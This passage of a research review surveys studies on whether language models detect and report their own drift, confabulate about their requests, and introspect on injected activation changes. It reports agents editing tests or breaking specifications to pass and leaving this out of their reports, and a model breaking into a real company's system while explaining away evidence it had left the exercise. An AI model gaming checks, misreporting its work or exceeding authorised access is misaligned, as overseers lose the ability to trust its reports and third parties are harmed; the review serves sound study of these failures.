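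People use their mistakes to judge whether their minds had wandered, and a bias towards claiming successes would distort a model's reports of drift in much the same way. If the result looks good, a model might say that it stayed on task, and it might disown conduct that looks bad. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 88% of inserted transcripts that showed serious misconduct, but the researchers had no genuine misconduct by the model to compare, so they couldn't tell whether it would disown that too.

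### When a model is wrong about its request

A model may also fail to report drift because it is mistaken about the task. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, created this situation in six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for a haiku on an unusual topic, such as a cellphone. Ou changed the topic inside the model, for example to a quark, without changing the written request.

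When told to quote the request word for word, the models returned the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. The four models whose poems Ou could score reliably also wrote 95 of their 96 haikus about the substituted topic. The models' reasoning was coherent and contained no sign of a conflict, so someone reading it without the original request would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

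Ou then tested three warnings in the prompt: a vague statement that something was off, an instruction to reread the request and check its subject, and a statement naming the true topic. Under each warning, only 3% or 4% of the haikus were about the true topic alone, though some others combined the two topics. Even when a warned model's quotation mentioned the true topic, the haiku failed to follow it in 83 of 90 cases.

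Some models explained the conflict by inventing a correction from the user. In one run, the prompt asked for a haiku about a quark, and the model wrote that the user had "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", though the user had never mentioned antibiotics. Ou found that one 7-billion-parameter model invented explanations like this in 8% of its chains of thought after the vague warning, 33% after the instruction to reread and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. In the rest, it simply asserted the wrong topic.

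These stories are confabulations, but the warnings may have encouraged some of them. The warning that named the true topic was part of the prompt and began "Wait, something is off", so a model that already had the wrong topic might reasonably infer that the user had changed their mind. This does not explain the models that treated the substituted topic as the correction instead, or those that acknowledged the supposed correction and then ignored it.

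Ou acknowledges that the model may instead be misperceiving its input and honestly reporting what it perceives. In a further test, Ou left the model's processing of the request and the warning undisturbed and made the change only at a later instruction to quote the request. The model still quoted the wrong topic in seven of eight cases, which suggests that it was not only misreading the original words. Under either interpretation, someone relying on the model's account gets a sincere but false answer about the task.

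### What this implies for drift that models produce themselves

Inserted text usually changes the subject abruptly, whereas natural drift may be gradual. The available results suggest that gradual drift would be harder to notice. Models recognised irrelevant thoughts more easily than misdirecting ones, and they could often find a sentence about the rainforest but not one loosely relevant to the problem.

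Natural drift also lacks some of the clues that inserted text provides. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged a passage as foreign, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they abandoned it. A model's own off-task reasoning has no foreign style to detect, and it may also be less surprising to the model. Just before an inserted passage begins, the model's activations will often favour a different continuation, and this mismatch could alert the model. When a model drifts by itself, its activations give at least some support to the step it takes.

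However, the experiments may exaggerate some difficulties. A model that drifts after a long period of useful work can return to that work, whereas Yang and colleagues started their models on the wrong problem. Ordinary drift also doesn't necessarily change what a model takes its request to be, which Ou changed deliberately. Researchers could check this by stopping a model that has drifted and asking it to quote its task. If it quotes the task correctly, it still has access to what it needs to compare its recent work with the task, and researchers could then ask whether that work serves the task.

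The results may not apply to the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, which none of these researchers tested. Yang, Napa, Ou and their colleagues used only open models, and the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 concerned inserted text, not drift. Napa and colleagues expect proprietary frontier models to be better at detecting changes. Some evidence suggests that models have improved at the related task of finding the first mistake in a written solution. Von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4 found it in 17% to 62% of cases, depending on the type of problem, compared with 64% to 92% for OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. But those models were judging solutions given to them as text. The models Yang and colleagues tested could also recognise irrelevant reasoning in text they were given, yet they failed to abandon it when it appeared in their own reasoning.

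## Do models catch their own drift without being asked?

A self-caught report from a language model would be a remark such as "Wait, that's not right". The models Napa and colleagues tested made no such remarks about unannounced edits to their reasoning, but McKenzie and colleagues obtained some by steering models off topic mid-response.

### Restarts under steering

The researchers used 38 everyday requests, such as "Explain how to organize a closet". As the model answered, they steered it at every token towards an unrelated topic, such as cookery. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. For each feature, the researchers adjusted the steering strength until the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Weaker steering did little, and stronger steering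 produced gibberish.

A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only where the responding model explicitly started over, for example with "Let me try again". Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models improved in under 1% of theirs. The models differ in training and architecture as well as size, so size may not explain the gap.

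The 7.4% understates how often Llama caught its drift, because some steered responses never drifted. First attempts were usually either mostly on topic or completely derailed, and their average score was 26. If on-topic answers scored about 90 and derailed ones about 0, roughly 70% derailed, and Llama restarted in about a tenth of those. In others, it may have returned to the topic without saying so. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for these silent recoveries, but a human rater gave its top-scoring examples an average of 3.3 out of 10, so they didn't use it for their results.

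Without steering, the models produced no restarts in 7,892 trials, so the restarts under steering were not just a habit of speech. These trials were an easy test for false alarms, though, because the unsteered answers averaged 91 out of 100 and contained little to correct.

### What one added sentence changed

McKenzie and colleagues then added a sentence to the requests telling the model to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off topic. With this sentence, Llama restarted in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%, and improved in 14.8%, up from 3.8%. About half of its restarts succeeded with or without the sentence.

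The sentence may have led the model to compare its text with the request more carefully. Or it may have made the model more likely to write a restart phrase on the same evidence, just as a person told to report every lapse might press the key more readily. McKenzie and colleagues don't treat the increase as evidence that the sentence engaged an existing monitoring process.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often the sentence causes restarts in on-topic answers. This could be hard to measure. If d-prime is 2.5 with and without the sentence, so that only readiness changes, the false-alarm rate would rise from about 0.004% to 0.15%, which a few hundred runs would probably miss. A better control would use on-topic answers that look like drift, such as an explanation of probability with a relevant discussion of card games.

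### Reading the text or sensing the disturbance

Off-topic text in its own response can be enough to make a model restart. When researchers prefilled an unsteered Llama's response with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered one, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same requests. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

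The same result shows that in more than 85% of cases, an undisturbed Llama did not explicitly restart when its own turn contained up to 2,000 characters on the wrong subject.

Reading explains less of what happens after a restart. The model often stays on topic even though the steering continues, perhaps because it now continues from on-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues checked this in 447 episodes. On average, steered responses with no added text scored 8.7, steered continuations of an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain some of the rest, since it can name the subject to avoid. The comparison may also favour the restarts, because the researchers selected episodes in which the model recovered but did not select the comparison runs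 by outcome.

### Features and training

The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They paired each request with its own answer or with the answer to another request, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce either rate, so the 26 features seem to contribute to restarting.

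However, about half of these features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so they are not simply off-topic detectors. Most restarts still occurred without them. As a group, they were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of corrected responses as in responses that were correct from the start, but any feature that responds to off-topic text would show this pattern. A comparison with off-topic responses that the model never corrected would be more informative.

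Training can make a model restart more often without making its restarts more likely to help. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on responses that went off topic, then contained an admission of the mistake and a proper answer. One response to a request about adding fractions began with Roman aqueducts. They trained the model only on the admission and the answer so that it would not learn to go off topic. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. They tested one training method on one small model and did not steer the model during training.

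### Do spontaneous doubts track real errors?

Reasoning models write similar remarks without steering, and estimates of how often they do so depend on what is counted. *The Value Axis* (2026) found phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in 35% of 4,550 solutions to competition mathematics problems. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) had a judge look for actual changes of strategy in over a million solutions to mathematics problems, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, mostly from small models. The judge found them in about 6%.

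*First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of models' reflections after a first answer leave it unchanged, and usually under 2% correct a wrong answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows at least half of the answers that models propose partway through a solution. Many of these words probably introduce routine checks rather than reports that something is wrong.

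Models are usually less accurate when they change strategy. In d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's mathematics tests, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 20% of solutions with a change and 54% of those without one, while GPT-4o was right in 34% and 66% respectively. They conclude that the changes are symptoms of instability, not a mechanism for self-correction. But a model that changed strategy only when it noticed trouble would produce the same pattern, because those solutions were already more likely to fail. For one small Qwen model, comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap from about 18 percentage points to 8, so problem difficulty explains part of it. The rest could exist because the changes did harm or because the solutions had already gone wrong.

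Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, avoided this ambiguity by inserting the errors themselves. They gave a model either a series of correct steps or the same steps with one arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether it wrote a word of doubt within two sentences. The table shows results for "wait" in the open model OLMo-3 7B, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

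| | After an error | After correct steps | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

"Wait" is more likely to appear after an error than after a correct step, and training increased both the share of errors followed by "wait" and the word's overall use. But when errors are rare, most uses will still be false alarms. If a tenth of steps contain an error, 1,000 steps at the later rates would produce about 74 justified uses of "wait" and 229 unjustified ones, so only 24% would follow an error.

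That may help explain a result in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). When reasoning models questioned their work although no contradiction had appeared, on average only 24.4% of these doubts arose in solutions that were wrong. Models without reasoning training almost never expressed such doubts. They corrected themselves in under 1% of responses, nearly always after a visible contradiction, which gradual drift often doesn't produce.

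The number of doubts a model writes also depends on its training text. Kou and colleagues studied 18 models that did not use "wait" before reinforcement learning. The training raised their accuracy on mathematics by a median of 43 percentage points, but 17 of them still almost never used the word. After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, 13 of 14 models started using it. A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in its activations instead of text. The model switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of questions, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the others.

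### Doubt supplied from outside

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models doubt their own mistakes as they make them. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated after every step how confident they were that they were still on track. Because the models were told to report their confidence, these reports are less spontaneous than an unprompted "wait", but the models got no hint of where an error might be. At their first error, their average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Their confidence distinguished sound steps from those at or after the first error with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

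Kou and colleagues measured a d-prime of 1.09 for all words of doubt after reinforcement learning. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. The gap between this and Theron's result may come from the models or from the use of percentages. It may also arise because Theron's models were judging their own mistakes, which, like natural drift, may be harder to notice than inserted ones.

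Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the error with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Inserting 10% raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, but inserting it after correct steps lowered the rate of correct answers by up to 22.8 points. The models could often correct an error when low confidence was inserted, but they did not state low confidence there on their own.

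General cues have improved accuracy in other experiments. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding the word "Wait" raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B without reasoning from 12% to 87%, slightly above its 84% with reasoning. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked models to reconsider every mathematics answer, right or wrong. The models corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 correct ones to wrong ones. Since a general cue can help this much, the sentence about going off topic could have raised Llama's restart rate without improving its ability to tell when it had drifted.

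### Agents that depart from their task

Agents can recognise a departure from their instructions and leave it out of their report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models 20 coding tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The instructions were to follow the specification and not to edit the tests. Five models often broke the specification or edited the tests to make every test pass. Two judge models checked whether the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning and whether it had explained the conflict in its final report.

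| Model | Departures in 120 runs | Recognised the conflict | Explained it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never departed from the specification, and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. For the other models, a report that doesn't mention the faulty test is weak evidence that the agent missed it. The reports may have been incomplete partly because the task was unclear, since the instructions also said that the code would be accepted once all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and inviting the agent to explain any conflict, no model departed from the specification in 280 runs. These conflicts were visible from the start, unlike goal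 drift that builds up over many steps.

Security tests in which Anthropic's models had to break into fictional targets provide some less controlled cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a research model that could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of the run, it realised it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack. Claude Opus 4.7 did not stop. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but in two of them it decided the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that explains away evidence like this can notice signs that it has left its task and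 still believe it has no drift to report.

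## Can models report changes inside their own computation?

The steered Llama that broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" had already written about body positions, so it may have found its mistake by reading its own text. To rule this out, researchers change a model's activations and ask about the change before the model has written anything, so the text is identical with and without the change. If the model still reports a change more often when there has been one, the information must have come from its activations.

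### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the best-known test of this kind, which first appeared in 2025. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected concepts into nine Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it began to answer the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The resulting vector roughly represents what distinguishes bread from other subjects.

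Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey began adding the vector just before this question and continued until the end of the answer.

A second model scored the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because the vector also pushes the model to write about bread, and a model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason can infer the injection from its own text. In one such case, Claude denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that this was odd.

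Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would put d-prime at about 1.0. D-prime would be higher if the true rate were lower, or if trials in which the model noticed an injection but misnamed it counted as successes.

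Opus 4.1 usually failed to report weak injections, while strong ones made it write about the injected concept instead of reporting an injected thought. With a strong "dust" vector, for example, it described a faint speck of dust. An injection could also affect the answer without being reported. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

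Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
- The description depends on that state, so it would change if the state changed.
- The influence is internal and does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- The model registers the state before describing it, and does not merely turn an urge to say a word into that word.

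The experiment tests the first three criteria fairly directly but, as Lindsey acknowledges, gives only indirect evidence on the fourth. A "love" vector could make a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" even if the model had detected nothing about its own state. It is less obvious why the same vector would make the model answer "yes" when asked about an injection.

The model might report an injection because the vectors make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and "yes" answers did not increase. The model could also report an injection because doing so lets it mention the concept. Lindsey therefore told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

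Success depended heavily on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of that concept. In ordinary use, nobody warns a drifting model that someone may have altered its thoughts, so its success rate is probably closer to 2 in 50.

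In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word had no such effect. Claude's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. When a model drifts on its own, there may be no mismatch between its earlier activations and the text for it to detect.

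### Noticing an injection without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, counting only coherent answers. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported 3.6% to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of cases. Llama 3.1 405B reported 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injection.

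The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with a partial sense of the injected concept should instead make related mistakes, such as "water" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then confabulate its content, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their own behaviour.

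The models sometimes named the right concept, but the injection may have pushed them towards the word as they wrote. When the researchers steered Qwen only until the end of the prompt, it detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in Qwen's answers, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for "apple" and other wrong guesses. But for injections in earlier layers, stopping the steering made no significant difference to naming, so a continuing push can't account for every correct answer.

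Some of the detections were probably not real. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, at many layers it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer where its answers about itself stood out, an injection led it to answer "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so the researchers believe that some detection at such layers is genuine. They had found little sign of a shift towards "yes" on simple factual questions, so control questions need to resemble the real one closely, or they can miss a bias that the wording of the experiment creates.

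### An injected concept or an unusual prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the injection from the unusual state by adding a condition they call "gaslighting". They left the activations unchanged and placed a passage before the question telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response.

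At first, the models could choose between only two answers, that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had. The table shows how often three of the models chose "injected".

| Model | No change | Injection | Gaslighting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injected thought over four times as often after reading in the prompt that it was obsessed with sushi as after a real injection. This may have been a reasonable choice, since only two answers were available. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a version with a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B had detected injections well with two answers, but with three it performed near chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

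Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat better with more conversational wording. It answered "injection" on 40% of trials with an injection, 17% of trials with a gaslighting prompt and 12% of trials with neither. Its answers therefore gave some information about the source, but it attributed almost as many injections to the prompt (38%) as it identified correctly.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success in the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities. But Llama-3.1-70B also answered that nothing had happened on 55% of the gaslighting trials, even though the manipulation was visible a few lines earlier. The model may have trouble with the question itself, which makes its failure to recognise injections harder to interpret. The researchers also used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which was layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B. A change that early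 may be hard to distinguish from a change to the text.

Passing the three-way test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues' definition of introspection, which requires one part of the computation to represent another part as its own state. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations grow too large. The rule could be accurate without representing anything about itself.

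What triggers detection matters for reports of drift, though whether to call it "introspection" may not. A detector of irregularity would react to a strange request that the model was handling correctly, and could miss an agent's drift over a series of ordinary-looking trades.

### How the models detect injections

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B and broke its activations down into features. They found two groups of features that work in sequence. "Gate" features favour the answer "no" and are active by default. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" respond to different kinds of injection, and each slightly reduces the activity of the gates. When that activity falls far enough, the model can answer "yes".

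To test this account, the researchers returned 200 gates to their normal activity during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity during an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. A default "no" would explain why false alarms are rare. The mechanism also fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, because many different injections affect the same gates, while the model identifies concepts mostly through separate mechanisms in later layers.

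Macar and colleagues also found that, for pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions 23.3% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that some vectors simply push the model towards "yes", because reversing such a vector would push it towards "no".

The ability depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. The untuned version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on good answers alone did not produce it.

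Later training can also suppress reports, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. At a weaker injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a d-prime of about 1.8, but so would the old ones if the true false-alarm rate was originally 0.1%. The model may therefore only have become more likely to say "yes", whether or not a concept was injected. The researchers also trained a single vector to improve the model's reports. Adding it to the activations in every run raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms, which is harder to explain as a general tendency to say "yes".

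In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues used a task that needed no judge. They listed ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to answer with the affected word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use anything it had written.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
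|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing the position at random would be right 10% of the time. These averages come from favourable conditions, because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that had worked best. The results also varied with the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection. Injecting random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy on the position to below chance, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the models' success.

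Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one word with router activity from an injection at a second word, the model usually named the second word. When they reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location, so a model can fail to report a correct answer that is present in its internal activity.

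Macar and colleagues found that attention heads mattered little for detection, which they traced to the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Their result may differ from Zou and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Zou and colleagues changed one earlier word, so attention had to carry the information to the point where the model answered. In a Lindsey-style experiment, the injection also reaches the final tokens of the prompt, where the answer begins.

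### Eight open models at chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no sign that their reports tracked changes to their computation. Ferrara altered a model's activations, for example by weakening them or setting them to zero, while it processed questions from twelve existing benchmarks. In the main tests, the model had to say whether its computation had changed and then answer the benchmark question.

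Ferrara compared the answers with three controls:

- In sham trials, the model received the same questions but nothing was altered.
- In random-change trials, Ferrara added a random vector, ideally one that disturbed the model's output as much as the real change did. This shows whether a model notices the particular change or only some disturbance.
- A text-only observer, a separate copy of the model, answered from the visible text alone. In the main tests it saw only the benchmark question, because there was no answer yet.

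The second control worked as intended only for Qwen2.5-7B, where the random change disturbed the output almost exactly as much as the real one. For Mistral-7B, the random change disturbed the output about 40% more than the real one, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the size of the vector.

The table compares altered trials with sham trials. Many replies were unreadable, which left few usable pairs for some models.

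| Model | Usable pairs | AUROC | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10 | 0.500 | 83–88% |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 0.527 | 19–30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0.500 | 0–2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 0.482 | 29–53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88 | 0.511 | 5–8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 86 | 0.500 | 4–8% |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 0.489 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | 0.417 | 79–88% |

Ferrara then collected far more data on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Over 11,216 pairs, the two models' combined AUROC was about 0.5007, which is chance level. Another 19,520 measurements on three models covered whole layers, individual attention heads and individual features at six depths. Again, the reports did not reliably beat chance. Ferrara also tried to collect spontaneous remarks about the changes, but this produced no usable comparison, so the results concern only answers to direct questions.

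To check that the test could detect a model able to report changes to its activations, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to do so. The model reported all 100 test changes, none of which it had seen in training, and made no false alarms in 100 sham trials. Its d-prime was 5.15, the highest that Ferrara's formula allows with 100 trials of each kind, and its AUROC was about 1. An activation classifier could also tell altered runs from sham runs in the two models Ferrara tried it on. The untrained models therefore did not fail because the scoring procedure was impossible to pass. However, the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise activations that Ferrara had replaced with random vectors, and these may be easier to detect than activations that were only weakened.

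The AUROC of 0.5007 is weaker evidence about the models' abilities than it seems. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so 0.5007 means the two rates differed by about 0.14 percentage points. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on every usable altered or sham trial, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B also supplied about two-thirds of the 11,216 pairs. If it answered in much the same way on those pairs, the combined AUROC could hardly have moved away from 0.5.

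Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was more informative than its yes-or-no answers. Confidence averaged 62% when the model wrongly denied a change and 86% when it correctly denied one, and separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the strongest result among eight models, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that confidence ratings can capture information that yes-or-no answers miss.

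Some models also responded to the random changes. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of trials with a random vector, compared with 7% of trials with the intended change and 5% of sham trials. In seven of the eight models, the random vector produced more reports than the intended change. Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to disturbance in general. The random vector may also have made the models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which the design can't rule out without unrelated control questions. Either way, the finding that models can't tell altered trials from sham ones applies to the changes Ferrara chose, not to every change.

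### What an equivalence test adds

Non-significant results, like Napa and colleagues' results near chance, do not always rule out a real ability. For example, an AUROC of 0.52 with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.60 is compatible with guessing, but also with an AUROC of 0.60, which could be useful.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They choose a margin, such as 0.01 on either side of 0.5, and test whether AUROC is both above 0.49 and below 0.51. If the data support both, the model's performance is equivalent to guessing within that margin.

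Ferrara instead calculated the smallest margin that the 11,216 pairs support. The estimated advantage was 0.07 percentage points of AUROC, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 points. The upper limit at the usual 5% level is therefore about 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.02, or just over 0.10 points. Ferrara reports a margin of 0.11 points at this level and 0.15 points at a much stricter one. A model with an advantage of 0.15 points would correctly order only about 15 more pairs in every 10,000 than a model that guessed.

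An ordinary significance test would have been misleading here, because with so many pairs even an advantage far too small to use was statistically significant. The 95% interval for d-prime ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062, which excludes zero.

The narrow margin applies only to the two models that supplied the pairs; the results for the other six are much less precise. It also accounts for chance variation but not for scoring decisions. Ferrara excluded pairs with an unreadable reply. Counting those replies as reports of no change moved d-prime from 0.004 to −0.122, because altered trials produced more unreadable replies than sham ones. Neither figure suggests a useful ability, but the difference between them is far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

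### Why the results conflict

These studies used different models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because three of them tested Llama-3.1-8B and reached different results.

| Study | Change | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Concept vector added throughout the question | Did someone inject a thought? | "Yes" on 36% of injection trials and 20% of control trials |
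| Ferrara | Altered activations in layer 16 | Did your computation change? | AUROC of 0.482 |
| Zou and colleagues | Concept vector added at one of ten words | Which word, if any? | Right word on 44% of injection trials; "none" on 63% of control trials |

Whether a model can report a change probably depends a great deal on the kind of change. A concept vector adds something recognisable that doesn't belong in the context, and researchers usually search for the layer and strength that produce the best reports. Ferrara mostly removed or weakened activations at fixed places, which left no foreign concept to notice. The choice of layer can also change the result for a single model. Gemma-3-27B detected about 39% of injections in layer 37 in Macar and colleagues' experiment, but only 11% in layer 8 in Singh and colleagues' two-answer test. There were no false alarms in either case, though the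 prompts and strengths also differed.

Training seems to affect a model's ability to report internal changes more than size does. Versions of the same model from different stages of training can differ completely in this ability. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, did best, but performance did not strongly follow capability among the other Claude models. Zou and colleagues obtained results well above chance from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

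Prompts affect both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. When Macar and colleagues asked models whether they noticed anything unusual, without explaining the setup, detection fell and false alarms rose. By contrast, the document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to their prompt made their Qwen model far more likely to report an injection.

The scoring rules also favour different outcomes. Lindsey required the right concept, so a model that noticed an injection but wrongly named it "apple" would have failed. Lederman and Mahowald would have counted that answer as a detection. Zou and colleagues took the permitted answer the model rated most likely, so every trial produced a usable answer, while Ferrara lost more than three-quarters of the replies from two models. Running Zou and colleagues' concept vectors through Ferrara's yes-or-no test would show whether the kind of change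 or the form of the question affects the results more.

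## Does a failed report mean that the model lacks the information?

A model can evidently contain information that its reports leave out. The models in Ferrara's main tests couldn't correctly report whether their activations had been altered, but a simple activation classifier could distinguish altered runs from sham runs in both models Ferrara tried it on.

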